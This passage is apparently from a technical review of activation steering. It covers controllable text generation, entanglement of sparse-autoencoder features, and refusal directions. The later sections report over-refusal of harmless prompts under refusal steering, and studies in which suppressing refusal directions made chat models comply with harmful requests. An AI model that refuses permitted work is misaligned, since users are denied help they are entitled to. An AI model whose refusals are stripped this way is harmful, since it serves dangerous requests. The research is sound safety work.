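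Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to control several attributes of text at once. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) tried to generate non-toxic text with positive or negative sentiment on one of four news topics. They took 10,000 sentences each from IMDb film reviews for sentiment, AGNews reports for topic and online comments for toxicity. An encoder turned each sentence into a latent code. A second network turned codes into prefixes, which are sets of vectors that a frozen language model processes before it continues a text. To request positive sports news, they blended the codes of positive reviews with those of sports reports.

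### How the film gets into the sentiment

Suppose that film reviews have an average code f and news reports an average code n. Positive sentiment adds s to a review's code, negative sentiment subtracts s, and sport adds t to a report's code. The average positive review is then f + s, the average sports report is n + t, and the point halfway between them is

½·(f + s + n + t)

This blend contains as much of the film component as of the news component.

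A difference of means avoids the problem if both groups are film reviews, because the film component f cancels: (f + s) − (f − s) = 2s. The film component remains if a researcher compares positive reviews with ordinary text rather than negative reviews. Even when both groups are reviews, some film content can remain if, for example, enthusiastic reviewers write more about the acting than disappointed ones do.

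During training, Gu and colleagues penalised the distance between the average codes of any two datasets. In the simple model, this pulls f and n together because the two sentiments cancel out in the average review. Without the penalty, classifier scores fell from 86.7 to 71.6 out of 100 for sentiment and from 84.8 to 75.9 for topic.

They also blended only the 200 examples of each attribute closest to a candidate blend, then repeated the search from the new blend. When they averaged 5,000 examples instead, which covers every positive review, the sentiment score was 70.5 and the topic score 67.9. The selection is much like choosing balanced examples in the toy model, since it tends to pick positive reviews that already resemble the requested kind of news.

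Some combinations are also rare in the news itself. Gu and colleagues point out that business and world news often covers unwelcome events, such as inflation or war. Contrastive Prefix, an earlier prefix method, scored 93.5 for business when it controlled only the topic, but 79.2 when the text also had to be negative and 41.7 when it had to be positive. Gu and colleagues' method scored 96.7 for negative business news and 91.7 for positive.

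### Requests for news that produced film reviews

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, tested how much such imbalances matter. They used a sentiment classifier to confirm that AGNews reports on world events and business lean negative. But for the experiment they set the imbalance themselves, making 70% of the sentences on every news topic negative and 30% positive.

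The ratio was the same for every topic, so sentiment did not correlate with topic within the news. But half of the film reviews were positive, compared with 30% of the news. In a pool of equal numbers of reviews and news sentences, positive sentiment and film correlate at about 0.20.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues reused the "balanced" dataset from Gu and colleagues. It has the same number of sentences on each topic, but Gu and colleagues sampled the news at random, so positive and negative sentences were probably not equally common. The table shows how well the output of Gu and colleagues' method matched the requested topic after training on each dataset.

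| Requested topic | Positive text, original data | Positive text, 70:30 data | Negative text, original data | Negative text, 70:30 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 58.0 | 40.8 | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| Sport | 86.6 | 30.2 | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| Business | 91.7 | 49.4 | 96.7 | 67.7 |
| Technology | 96.1 | 94.1 | 98.0 | 95.0 |

On average, the topic score fell about 30 points for positive text and 12 for negative text. A likely reason is that the skewed data contained few positive news sentences to connect the positive film reviews with the news.

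The largest drop was for positive sports news, where the topic score fell from 86.6 to 30.2 while the sentiment score rose from 84.7 to 99.1. Most of the text was no longer about sport. Part of that drop may come from a stronger push towards positive sentiment, because Liu and colleagues tuned the attribute weights separately for each combination.

In one published example, a model asked to continue the words "More importantly" as positive sports news wrote "this movie is a great story". Liu and colleagues print 64 such examples, one for each pairing of eight methods with eight combinations of attributes. Every request was for news, yet 12 of the texts mention a film or movie, and eight of those 12 were supposed to be positive. These are selected examples, so they don't reliably show how often this happens.

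### What rebalancing fixed

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGIC, rebalances the data in two ways. During training, it pairs each news sentence with another on the same topic that has the opposite sentiment. It also splits each sentence's code into a topic part and a sentiment part, then adds the topic part of one sentence to the sentiment part of another. This gives a counterfactual code, such as one for a cheerful report about a company whose actual report was gloomy.

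MAGIC performed almost as well on the skewed data as on the original data, averaging 92.6 and 92.9 across sentiment, topic and non-toxicity. PriorControl, the best competing method, averaged 86.2 and 92.2. Leaving the counterfactual codes out of MAGIC's training lowered its topic score on the skewed data from 88.5 to 86.1, and also leaving out the paired sentences lowered it further to 83.1.

Counterfactual codes helped more when MAGIC generated text. At that stage, it creates extra codes with the requested combination of attributes and includes them in the search for a suitable blend. Without this step, the topic score was only 79.1. Even the full method sometimes drifted into film reviews, and it produced two of the 12 film texts. One was supposed to be positive technology news but ended with praise for the acting and cinematography.

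Liu and colleagues also tested whether the sentiment part of a code contained topic information. When they generated world news with sentiment parts from business reports, the topic score fell from 90.7 to 74.9, so the sentiment part must have carried some business content. But the scores for sport and technology fell by less than one point on average when the sentiment parts came from other topics.

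Topic scores were still lower for positive text than for negative text. On the skewed data, Liu and colleagues report a topic score of 93.4 for negative business news and 64.8 for positive business news. On the original data, the scores were 91.5 and 68.0, so the 70:30 ratio explains little of the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's weaker control of positive sentiment to biases from its pretraining, which rebalancing the examples cannot remove.

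MAGIC used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The scores are useful for comparing ways of preparing the data, but a modern model would be much less likely to switch from sport to cinema mid-sentence.

### Sentiment vectors in newer models

Recent studies more often use steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early sentiment vector that Turner and colleagues computed from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". Neither prompt is about films, but the vector can still pick up differences between the two words other than sentiment, such as romance.

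*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) used sentiment vectors to steer summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The summaries became steadily more positive or negative as the steering strength increased. Sentiment scores don't measure whether a summary also strayed from its subject. The study used separate vectors to steer towards chosen topics. These worked better as the strength rose to 2, but at a strength of 5 the text deteriorated and the topic scores fell.

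*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured whether steered text stayed on topic across five categories of behaviour. Topical relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods. Coherence was also much lower, at 49.3 compared with about 88, so much of the lost relevance may come from general damage to the text rather than a shift to a correlated subject. These averages are not specific to sentiment.

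In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that steering systematically changed a text's formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. Adding a second vector aimed at the affected property reversed about 78% of the unintended changes and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93% of the texts. This suggests that many of these side effects can be corrected without changing the original vector. But these properties concern how a text presents its subject, and a text can become more formal without changing topic.

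### Four concepts in generated sentences

A more controlled test requires sentences whose sentiment and topic are both known. *From Isolation to Entanglement* used a custom grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One positive science sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings."

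They then introduced a correlation between positive sentiment and science by including more sentences that combined the two, varying its strength from 0 to 1 across versions of the data. They used these versions to train linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed fixed, so the planted correlation could affect only the probes and SAEs. In the experiments with small image models, by contrast, researchers planted the correlation in the generator's training data.

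The researchers measured how well each tool identified a concept on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. For an SAE, they took the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with the concept in the training data and computed its correlation with the concept on the test sentences. For a probe, they computed the correlation using its output. The mean correlation coefficient is the average of these correlations over all the concepts.

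Probes outscored the other methods at planted correlations below 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, then declined, and dropped sharply from 0.9 onwards. The toy model predicts roughly this pattern. With a noise variance of 0.1, a least-squares probe's output should correlate with its concept on the test data at 0.95 when the training correlation is 0 or 0.5, at 0.91 when it is 0.9, and at 0.67 when it is 1. The difference of means would already drop to 0.85 at a training correlation of 0.5.

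These results fit the first of the four possible sources of entanglement, skewed examples, because the language model stayed the same and only the probes' training data changed. When the correlation was below about 0.5, the probes still found directions that identified each concept on its own. Correlating the past tense with the passive voice instead produced a similar pattern.

The SAEs identified concepts less accurately than the probes, but most of their features responded to only one concept. The researchers measured this with a disentanglement score. Like the entanglement score for the small image models, it depends on how important each feature is to classifiers that predict the concepts. If Rᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, its score is

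Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ·log Rᵢⱼ

A feature scores 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them, when the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. The average score was high for every type of SAE, but each concept was usually spread over several features. For most types, adding features to a probe didn't help much after about ten.

One type of SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between two sentences' activations rather than from individual activations. Its identification scores stayed steady even when the planted correlation was complete. Judged on identification alone, the best SAEs might therefore seem safe for steering even when their training data is skewed.

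### Steering one feature at a time

To test this, the researchers steered with one feature per concept. They set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data, used the SAE to decode the features back into an activation, and added the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. For an ordinary SAE, this amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the original activation. They then measured the change in every concept using last-layer probes trained on data without the planted correlation.

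The intended concept became more likely, but so did many unrelated ones, while others became less likely. The researchers summarised the effects in two scores. Let Δ(z, f) be the size of the change in the log probability of concept z after steering with feature f. For a concept zᵢ and its own feature fᵢ, the scores are

selectivity = Δ(zᵢ, fᵢ) / Σⱼ Δ(zⱼ, fᵢ)

independence = Δ(zᵢ, fᵢ) / Σⱼ Δ(zᵢ, fⱼ)

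Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects on other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects of other concepts' features on that concept. Both measures exclude alternative values of the same concept because, for example, more positive sentiment should make negative sentiment less likely.

The table shows the average selectivity at a low and a high planted correlation.

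| Type of SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A feature for positive sentiment can affect eight values of the other concepts (two voices, two tenses and four domains). If it changed all eight as much as it changed positive sentiment, its selectivity would be 1/8, or about 0.13. At a selectivity of 0.30, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect, so on average each of the eight changes about 40% as much as positive sentiment does. Average independence was similarly low, between 0.21 and 0.42.

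Some features did much better than average. The best selectivity for a single feature ranged from 0.61 to 2.74, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation. But 2.74 was exceptional, and most of the best values were close to 1, which means the combined side effects were about as large as the intended change.

The scores exaggerate the side effects somewhat. A concept with two values counts twice, since any rise in the probability of the passive voice is also a fall in that of the active voice. Log probabilities also have a ceiling. If positive sentiment starts at a probability of one third, its log probability can rise by at most 1.1, while that of an unrelated concept can fall without limit. Very strong steering can therefore lower the selectivity score by itself. Side effects on many unrelated concepts also appeared when changes were measured in log odds, which have no such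 ceiling.

The low selectivity could also have come from choosing features that detect a concept well but steer it poorly. The researchers therefore also selected features by estimating each one's effect on a probe at the last layer. Steering with these features produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity and independence.

Skewed training data does not explain these results either. If it were the main cause, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 should have lowered the scores. Of the 12 average scores for selectivity and independence, seven rose, two stayed the same and three fell. However, the planted correlation was only between positive sentiment and science, so an average over all concepts could hide a stronger connection between those two.

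A published example from Pythia-70M suggests that an extreme correlation can still matter. Researchers steered the model towards positive sentiment as it continued the words "It has been found that". With a feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, the model wrote repetitively about "the most important part of the process". With a feature from an SAE trained on data with a correlation of 1, it wrote about "a high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system". Steering towards positive sentiment had also introduced a technical subject, although this is a single text from a very small model.

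The side effects at a correlation of 0.1 must come mainly from somewhere else. Overlap in meaning, the fourth source, is an unlikely explanation for concepts as different as tense and sentiment. That leaves how the language model stores the concepts and how its later layers process the push. The model may store the concepts along overlapping directions, but it can't have merged them completely, because each probe read its own concept accurately and performed no better than chance on the others.

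The researchers trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the model's last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer. If they also steered at the last layer with the sparse shift autoencoders, there were no later layers between the steering and the probe that measured its effect. Yet at a correlation of 0.1, selectivity was only slightly higher than for the other SAEs. This suggests that overlapping directions can cause much of the problem without any contribution from later layers, though the overlap could come from the SAE's imperfect features as well as from the language model.

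*From Isolation to Entanglement* does not show whether steering along the probes' directions would have been more selective, because the researchers steered only with SAE features and used probes only to identify concepts and measure the effects of steering. They cite earlier benchmarks in which probes and differences of means generally outperformed SAEs, but those benchmarks tested one concept at a time. A direct comparison would steer with SAE features, probes and differences of means, match their effects on the target concept, and then measure the changes in the other concepts.

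### Disjoint features with side effects

The researchers also tested whether features interfere with each other. They call two features disjoint if steering with both has the same effect as adding up their separate effects:

change(fᵢ and fⱼ together) = change(fᵢ alone) + change(fⱼ alone)

They predicted the combined changes in log odds from the separate ones. The predictions explained 93 to 100% of the variance in the measured changes, and the result was much the same at high and low planted correlations.

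Features can pass this test and still be unselective. Suppose a sentiment feature raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 4 and of science by 2, while a science feature raises them by 1 and 4. If steering with both raises them by 5 and 6, the features are disjoint by this definition, even though the sentiment feature also makes the text more likely to be about science.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the features use separate parts of the activation. If the log odds depend linearly on the activation, the effects of any two pushes add up, even when both go in the same direction. The results are therefore better evidence that the model responds almost linearly to these pushes than that it represents the concepts separately. They also make a sharp threshold, like the one in the invented StyleGAN example, less likely here. The test is easiest to pass when one feature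 causes nearly all of the change, so passing is less informative for pairs in which the second feature has little effect.

The correction based on measured score changes might remove StyleGAN's unwanted glasses, and it might also work here if the model responds almost linearly. In the sentiment and science example, subtracting half a science step from each sentiment step would cancel the rise in science and still raise positive sentiment by 3.5. The researchers did not try this, and they suggest that future methods for finding features should aim directly for independent effects.

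## Refusal steering and the behaviours it moves

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that would help somebody cause harm. The trained models still sometimes comply with harmful requests, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Researchers call the second mistake over-refusal, or false refusal. Steering seems to adjust refusal with less compute than retraining, but steering towards refusal also affects how models respond to harmless requests. Steering one safety behaviour can also shift others, from flattery to political opinions.

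### What a refusal direction contains

A refusal direction is usually a difference of means, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compute it from 128 prompts of each kind, with the harmful ones drawn from safety-testing datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Adding the direction to the activations makes a model refuse more, and suppressing it makes the model refuse less.

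These examples are badly confounded. The harmful prompts ask about weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones ask for things like a list of world religions, so the two sets differ in subject, wording and tone as well as in whether the model should refuse. In the toy model, a stands for harm and b for dangerous-sounding words. Few everyday instructions mention poison, so r is close to 1, and the direction u + r·v contains almost as much of the wording as of the harm. The model also refuses one set and answers the other, so the direction can include the words the model is about to use.

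Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found evidence of this last component in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. They computed a direction from ten harmful and ten neutral prompts, then added it while the model answered questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The model already declined these questions without steering, usually by talking about being a language model. With the direction added, it still declined most of them, but terms about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

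The vocabulary could have entered the direction through the examples, since only the harmful prompts lead to replies about harm. But the direction might mark the request as harmful, and later layers might then produce words that fit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only ten test questions.

Matched pairs keep the subject of the request from confounding the vector. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 pairs of openings, one refusing and one complying, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". Both sides of each pair contain the same instruction, so its subject cancels out. The resulting vector captures how a refusal begins but contains little information about which requests warrant one, so it pushes the model to refuse whatever the user asks.

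### Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 refusal directions, each computed from a different set of prompts. The reasons for refusing range from hate speech and crime to missing information and tasks that the model cannot do. One set consists of benign prompts that models refuse by mistake. Each direction is the average activation on 32 prompts from its set minus the average on 32 benign prompts.

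Most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. That overlap could reflect a large shared component, or it could come from the method alone, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign average and the averages of two refusal sets are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the benign average to the refusal averages are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Steering is a better test of whether the directions do the same thing.

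Joad and colleagues ran this test on 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 benign ones. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows the share of prompts that three models refused when steered along four of the directions.

| Source of the direction | Gemma, should decline | Gemma, benign | Llama, should decline | Llama, benign | Qwen, should decline | Qwen, benign |
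|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Unanswerable requests | 96% | 93% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 65% | 70% | 50% | 47% |

Refusals rose almost equally for harmful and benign requests. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering. The steered models mostly stopped complying with harmful requests, but they stopped answering benign ones as well. At these steering strengths, the effect is close to its maximum, where any two directions would look alike. However, Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering, and the two refusal rates still rose in parallel.

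A linear model shows why a better steering direction would not prevent over-refusal. Suppose that later layers refuse whenever the score w·h exceeds a threshold t. Steering adds s·d to every activation, which raises every score by the same amount, s·(w·d). This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so a benign prompt that scored above a harmful one still does. Over-refusal would therefore occur even if d contained nothing except refusal, unlike the glasses that appear when a face is edited to look older.

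The directions produced different kinds of refusal. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasising that the model isn't human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from hate speech and crime produced moral judgements.

To look for a common cause, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with the average direction of ten refusal features again raised both refusal rates. In one case, steering with the crime features made Llama refuse 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of those it should have declined.

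### One dimension for safety, more than five for refusal in general

If one direction is enough to control refusal, adding more should make little difference. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably strengthen and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and counted a steered response as a success only if it was also coherent.

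The experiments covered two kinds of refusal. The examples for safety refusal were 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusal, each pair contained the same harmless question, once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. One direction was enough to control safety refusal, and adding more helped little, but even five directions did not reliably control general refusal. In Qwen, trying to suppress general refusal also made the responses less coherent, possibly because the directions overlap with ones the model needs for other purposes.

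The directions from the safety examples had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction to decline every request, so what researchers call the refusal direction does not cover all refusals. It may depend more on signs of a harmful request that the model detects in the prompt. One would expect this because the examples also differ in subject and wording.

The comparison changes the point at which activations are read as well as the kind of refusal, though. Wang, Miehling and colleagues read them at the last token of each example, which is the end of the prompt in the safety examples, before the response begins, but the end of a finished answer in the general examples. The five directions may have failed partly because they capture the end of a refusal better than what determines whether the model refuses. Reading the activations at the start of the response in both kinds of example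 would show how much this matters.

### The cost to general abilities

Steering may make a model's answers to some harmless questions worse, even if it still answers all of them. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. From the sparse autoencoder features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, they chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of other unsafe prompts. They then held this feature at a fixed high value while the model ran.

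The table shows the results at two values. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Measure | Unsteered | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
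| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher value, the model solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as before. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the benchmark questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain the loss. On MMLU, it began to favour option C regardless of the question. A system prompt that told the model to consider safety also made it refuse more safe prompts (18.1%), but left MMLU at 68.0% and GSM8K at 83.5%.

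Accuracy may drop because the model uses the refusal feature for other tasks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by amplifying a feature for philosophy, which made the model bring up Western philosophy in unrelated answers. Accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from amplifying any one feature so strongly, since that moves the activation away from the states the model normally produces. In a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 60.7%.

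Later work suggests that strengthening refusal need not have side effects this large. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compared two ways of strengthening refusal in Gemma-2-9B: amplifying features of a sparse autoencoder and adding an ordinary refusal direction. Both changed the activations by the same amount. Amplifying the features reduced harmful answers more, but the model's reasoning collapsed. Adding the refusal direction left accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K flat. The size of the change alone can't explain this difference, so its direction must matter too.

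### Side effects across nine areas of behaviour

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can miss changes in how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, checked for such changes with 18 datasets that cover nine areas, which they call perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias, meaning stereotypes in answers to multiple-choice questions
- explicit bias, meaning agreement with toxic statements about groups of people
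- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer contradicts the text supplied with the question
- extrinsic hallucination, where it makes claims that nothing supports
- social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, such as avoiding common misconceptions
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in five of these areas, reducing each kind of bias and hallucination separately and weakening refusal. They did not strengthen refusal because doing so tends to make a model decline everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. The refusal results therefore cover the side effects of weakening refusal, which may differ from those of strengthening it.

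Three of the five steering methods (DIM, ACE and CAA) find a direction using a difference of means, and the other two (PCA and LAT) use a principal component of the contrasts. DIM and ACE then reduce the activation's component along the direction, while CAA, PCA and LAT add the direction to the activation.

Siu and colleagues measure the intended effect and the side effects with two formulas. Let y be the score on a dataset before steering and y' the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1:

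effectiveness = average over the targeted datasets of (y' − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (y' − y)²)

Entanglement is the root mean square of the score changes, so large changes count for more. If one of ten datasets changes by 20 percentage points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is 6.3%. If all ten change by 2 points, the entanglement is 2%, although the average change is the same. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that flatters its users less after steering gets the same entanglement as one that flatters them more by the same amount.

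Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most. Averaged over the methods and datasets, their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. In individual cases, social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and weakening refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning changed little, with entanglement always below 2%.

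The small effect on reasoning contrasts with the collapse in Phi-3 Mini, but Siu and colleagues had excluded the most disruptive settings, discarding any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on Alpaca prompts by more than a set limit. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Like the side-effect measure that Sadeghi and Becker used on neutral sentences, the filter can miss changes that appear only in other texts, such as flattery of a user who wants agreement.

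No method was best in every case. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for bias and hallucination. A negative value means the targeted behaviour got worse.

| Method | Hallucination, Gemma | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen | Bias, Gemma | Bias, Llama | Bias, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
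| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

LAT has the best ratio for bias in Gemma and Qwen but the worst in Llama. PCA is the best method against hallucination in Llama but makes it worse in Gemma. A researcher who tested only one model could easily recommend the wrong method for another.

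Side effects can be larger than the intended change even when the ratio is high, because effectiveness is a share of the possible improvement, while entanglement is a plain difference in scores. If steering raises a score from 90 to 92%, it achieves a fifth of the possible improvement, so effectiveness is 0.2. With an entanglement of 0.04, the ratio is 5, although the typical side effect of 4 points is twice the intended gain of 2. This matters most for bias, where the models already scored well and effectiveness stayed below 20%.

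Siu and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments measure scores and do not trace what happens inside the model.

Some of their results suggest that the steering examples aren't the only cause. They removed prompts about hate speech and stereotypes from the refusal data to avoid an overlap with bias. Weakening refusal still made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements, but it hardly changed Qwen. The models received the same kind of examples, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from the layer and strength chosen for each. However, other harmful prompts remained in the data, and their subjects could also connect the two behaviours.

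### Steering only when a prompt passes a test

Constantly steering a model towards refusal also affects harmless prompts, so Lee and colleagues steer only on prompts that seem harmful. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), is the best-known form of gated steering. It uses a behaviour vector v, which is the refusal vector from the matched pairs, and a condition vector c, which is used to detect whether a prompt belongs to the category the model should refuse.

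To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm and paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component. This is the direction along which the pooled examples vary most, and they expect it to be the difference between the harmful prompts and the Alpaca instructions.

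When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine between h and this projection. Without a further adjustment that Lee and colleagues make in practice, the result is

|h·c| / (|h|·|c|)

This is the absolute value of the ordinary cosine between h and c. The method then compares it with a threshold θ. In one version of the rule, the gate opens when the cosine is greater than θ:

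h' = h + g·α·v, where g = 1 if the gate opens and 0 if it stays closed

Here α is the strength of the push. Once the gate has opened, the model receives the push for the rest of its response.

A computer search chooses the layer for the test, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below it. The search maximises the F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate was at layer 7 and opened when the cosine was less than 0.048. Harmful prompts can overlap less with the vector for harm than harmless ones do because new activations still contain the overall mean that Lee and colleagues subtracted when they computed c, and taking the absolute value hides the sign. The number 0.048 is therefore only a dividing line that worked on the training prompts.

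Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, with CAST | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

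Without the gate, the same vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. A gate can raise refusals of harmful prompts without a similar rise for harmless ones because, unlike a fixed push, it varies the steering by prompt.

The correlation that contaminates a refusal direction helps the gate on this test, because the gate can use any of subject, wording or tone to tell a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe. The gate can fail when these cues don't match the harmfulness of the request, as in the question about killing a Python process. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the harmless training prompts, so the low rates of false refusal don't show how CAST handles such questions.

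The gate also works less well when categories resemble each other. Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one category at a time by making it refuse everything outside that category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories they tested.

Other gates depend just as much on how they are built. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards constructive alternatives instead of a flat refusal, but only when the model's internal state already points towards refusing. This gate reduced unnecessary changes on benign prompts. However, a version that checked only one layer triggered steering on nearly every input in Qwen2.5, so the method checks all layers by default. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead builds the restriction into the steering itself, using a null-space constraint.

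### What gating does to the side effects

Siu and colleagues added a CAST-style gate to their five methods and dropped the filter on Alpaca prompts. The fairest baseline is steering with neither a gate nor a filter. When the target was refusal, gated steering was as effective as this baseline and reduced entanglement to about the level achieved with the filter. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective of the three versions and added only minor side effects.

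The gate did worse on bias. The bias questions resembled the Alpaca prompts that Siu and colleagues had used to calibrate it, and the gate opened too often, including on prompts that didn't need steering. A question that invites a stereotype can look like any other multiple-choice question, so it is harder to recognise by its subject than a harmful request is.

A gate can lower the measured entanglement without making the push more selective. Suppose a push changes a score by 20 percentage points when applied to every prompt in a dataset. If a gate limits the push to one prompt in ten, and those prompts are typical, the score changes by only 2 points, but the side effect on each steered prompt is just as large.

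Whether a gate is enough depends on the behaviour being steered. If it opens for a request to plan a crime, the model should refuse, so any loss of arithmetic ability matters little. Side effects matter more when steering against hallucination, because the user still needs an answer to the question that opened the gate. Even with a gate, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, much more biased and less reliable on moral questions.

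### Separating mistaken from warranted refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues changed the direction itself, to get chat models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. They computed a direction r for warranted refusals and a direction w for mistaken ones. The direction r is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. For w, they replaced the harmful prompts with harmless ones from the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark that the model wrongly refuses.

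The two directions overlap. When Wang, Hu and colleagues suppressed w in Llama 2 7B Chat, the model answered all the OR-Bench questions, compared with 14.8% before. But it also complied with 46.1% of harmful requests, up from 2.3%. They therefore applied the projection fix, with r scaled to length 1:

w' = w − λ·(r·w)·r

At λ = 1, w' is orthogonal to r, so suppressing w' does not change an activation's component along r. If the model relies on r to recognise harmful requests, it should still refuse them. In the same test, the model now complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, close to the original rate, and still answered 65.6% of OR-Bench questions.

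The table shows how often five models complied before and after the correction. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench, and the other two columns cover only harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
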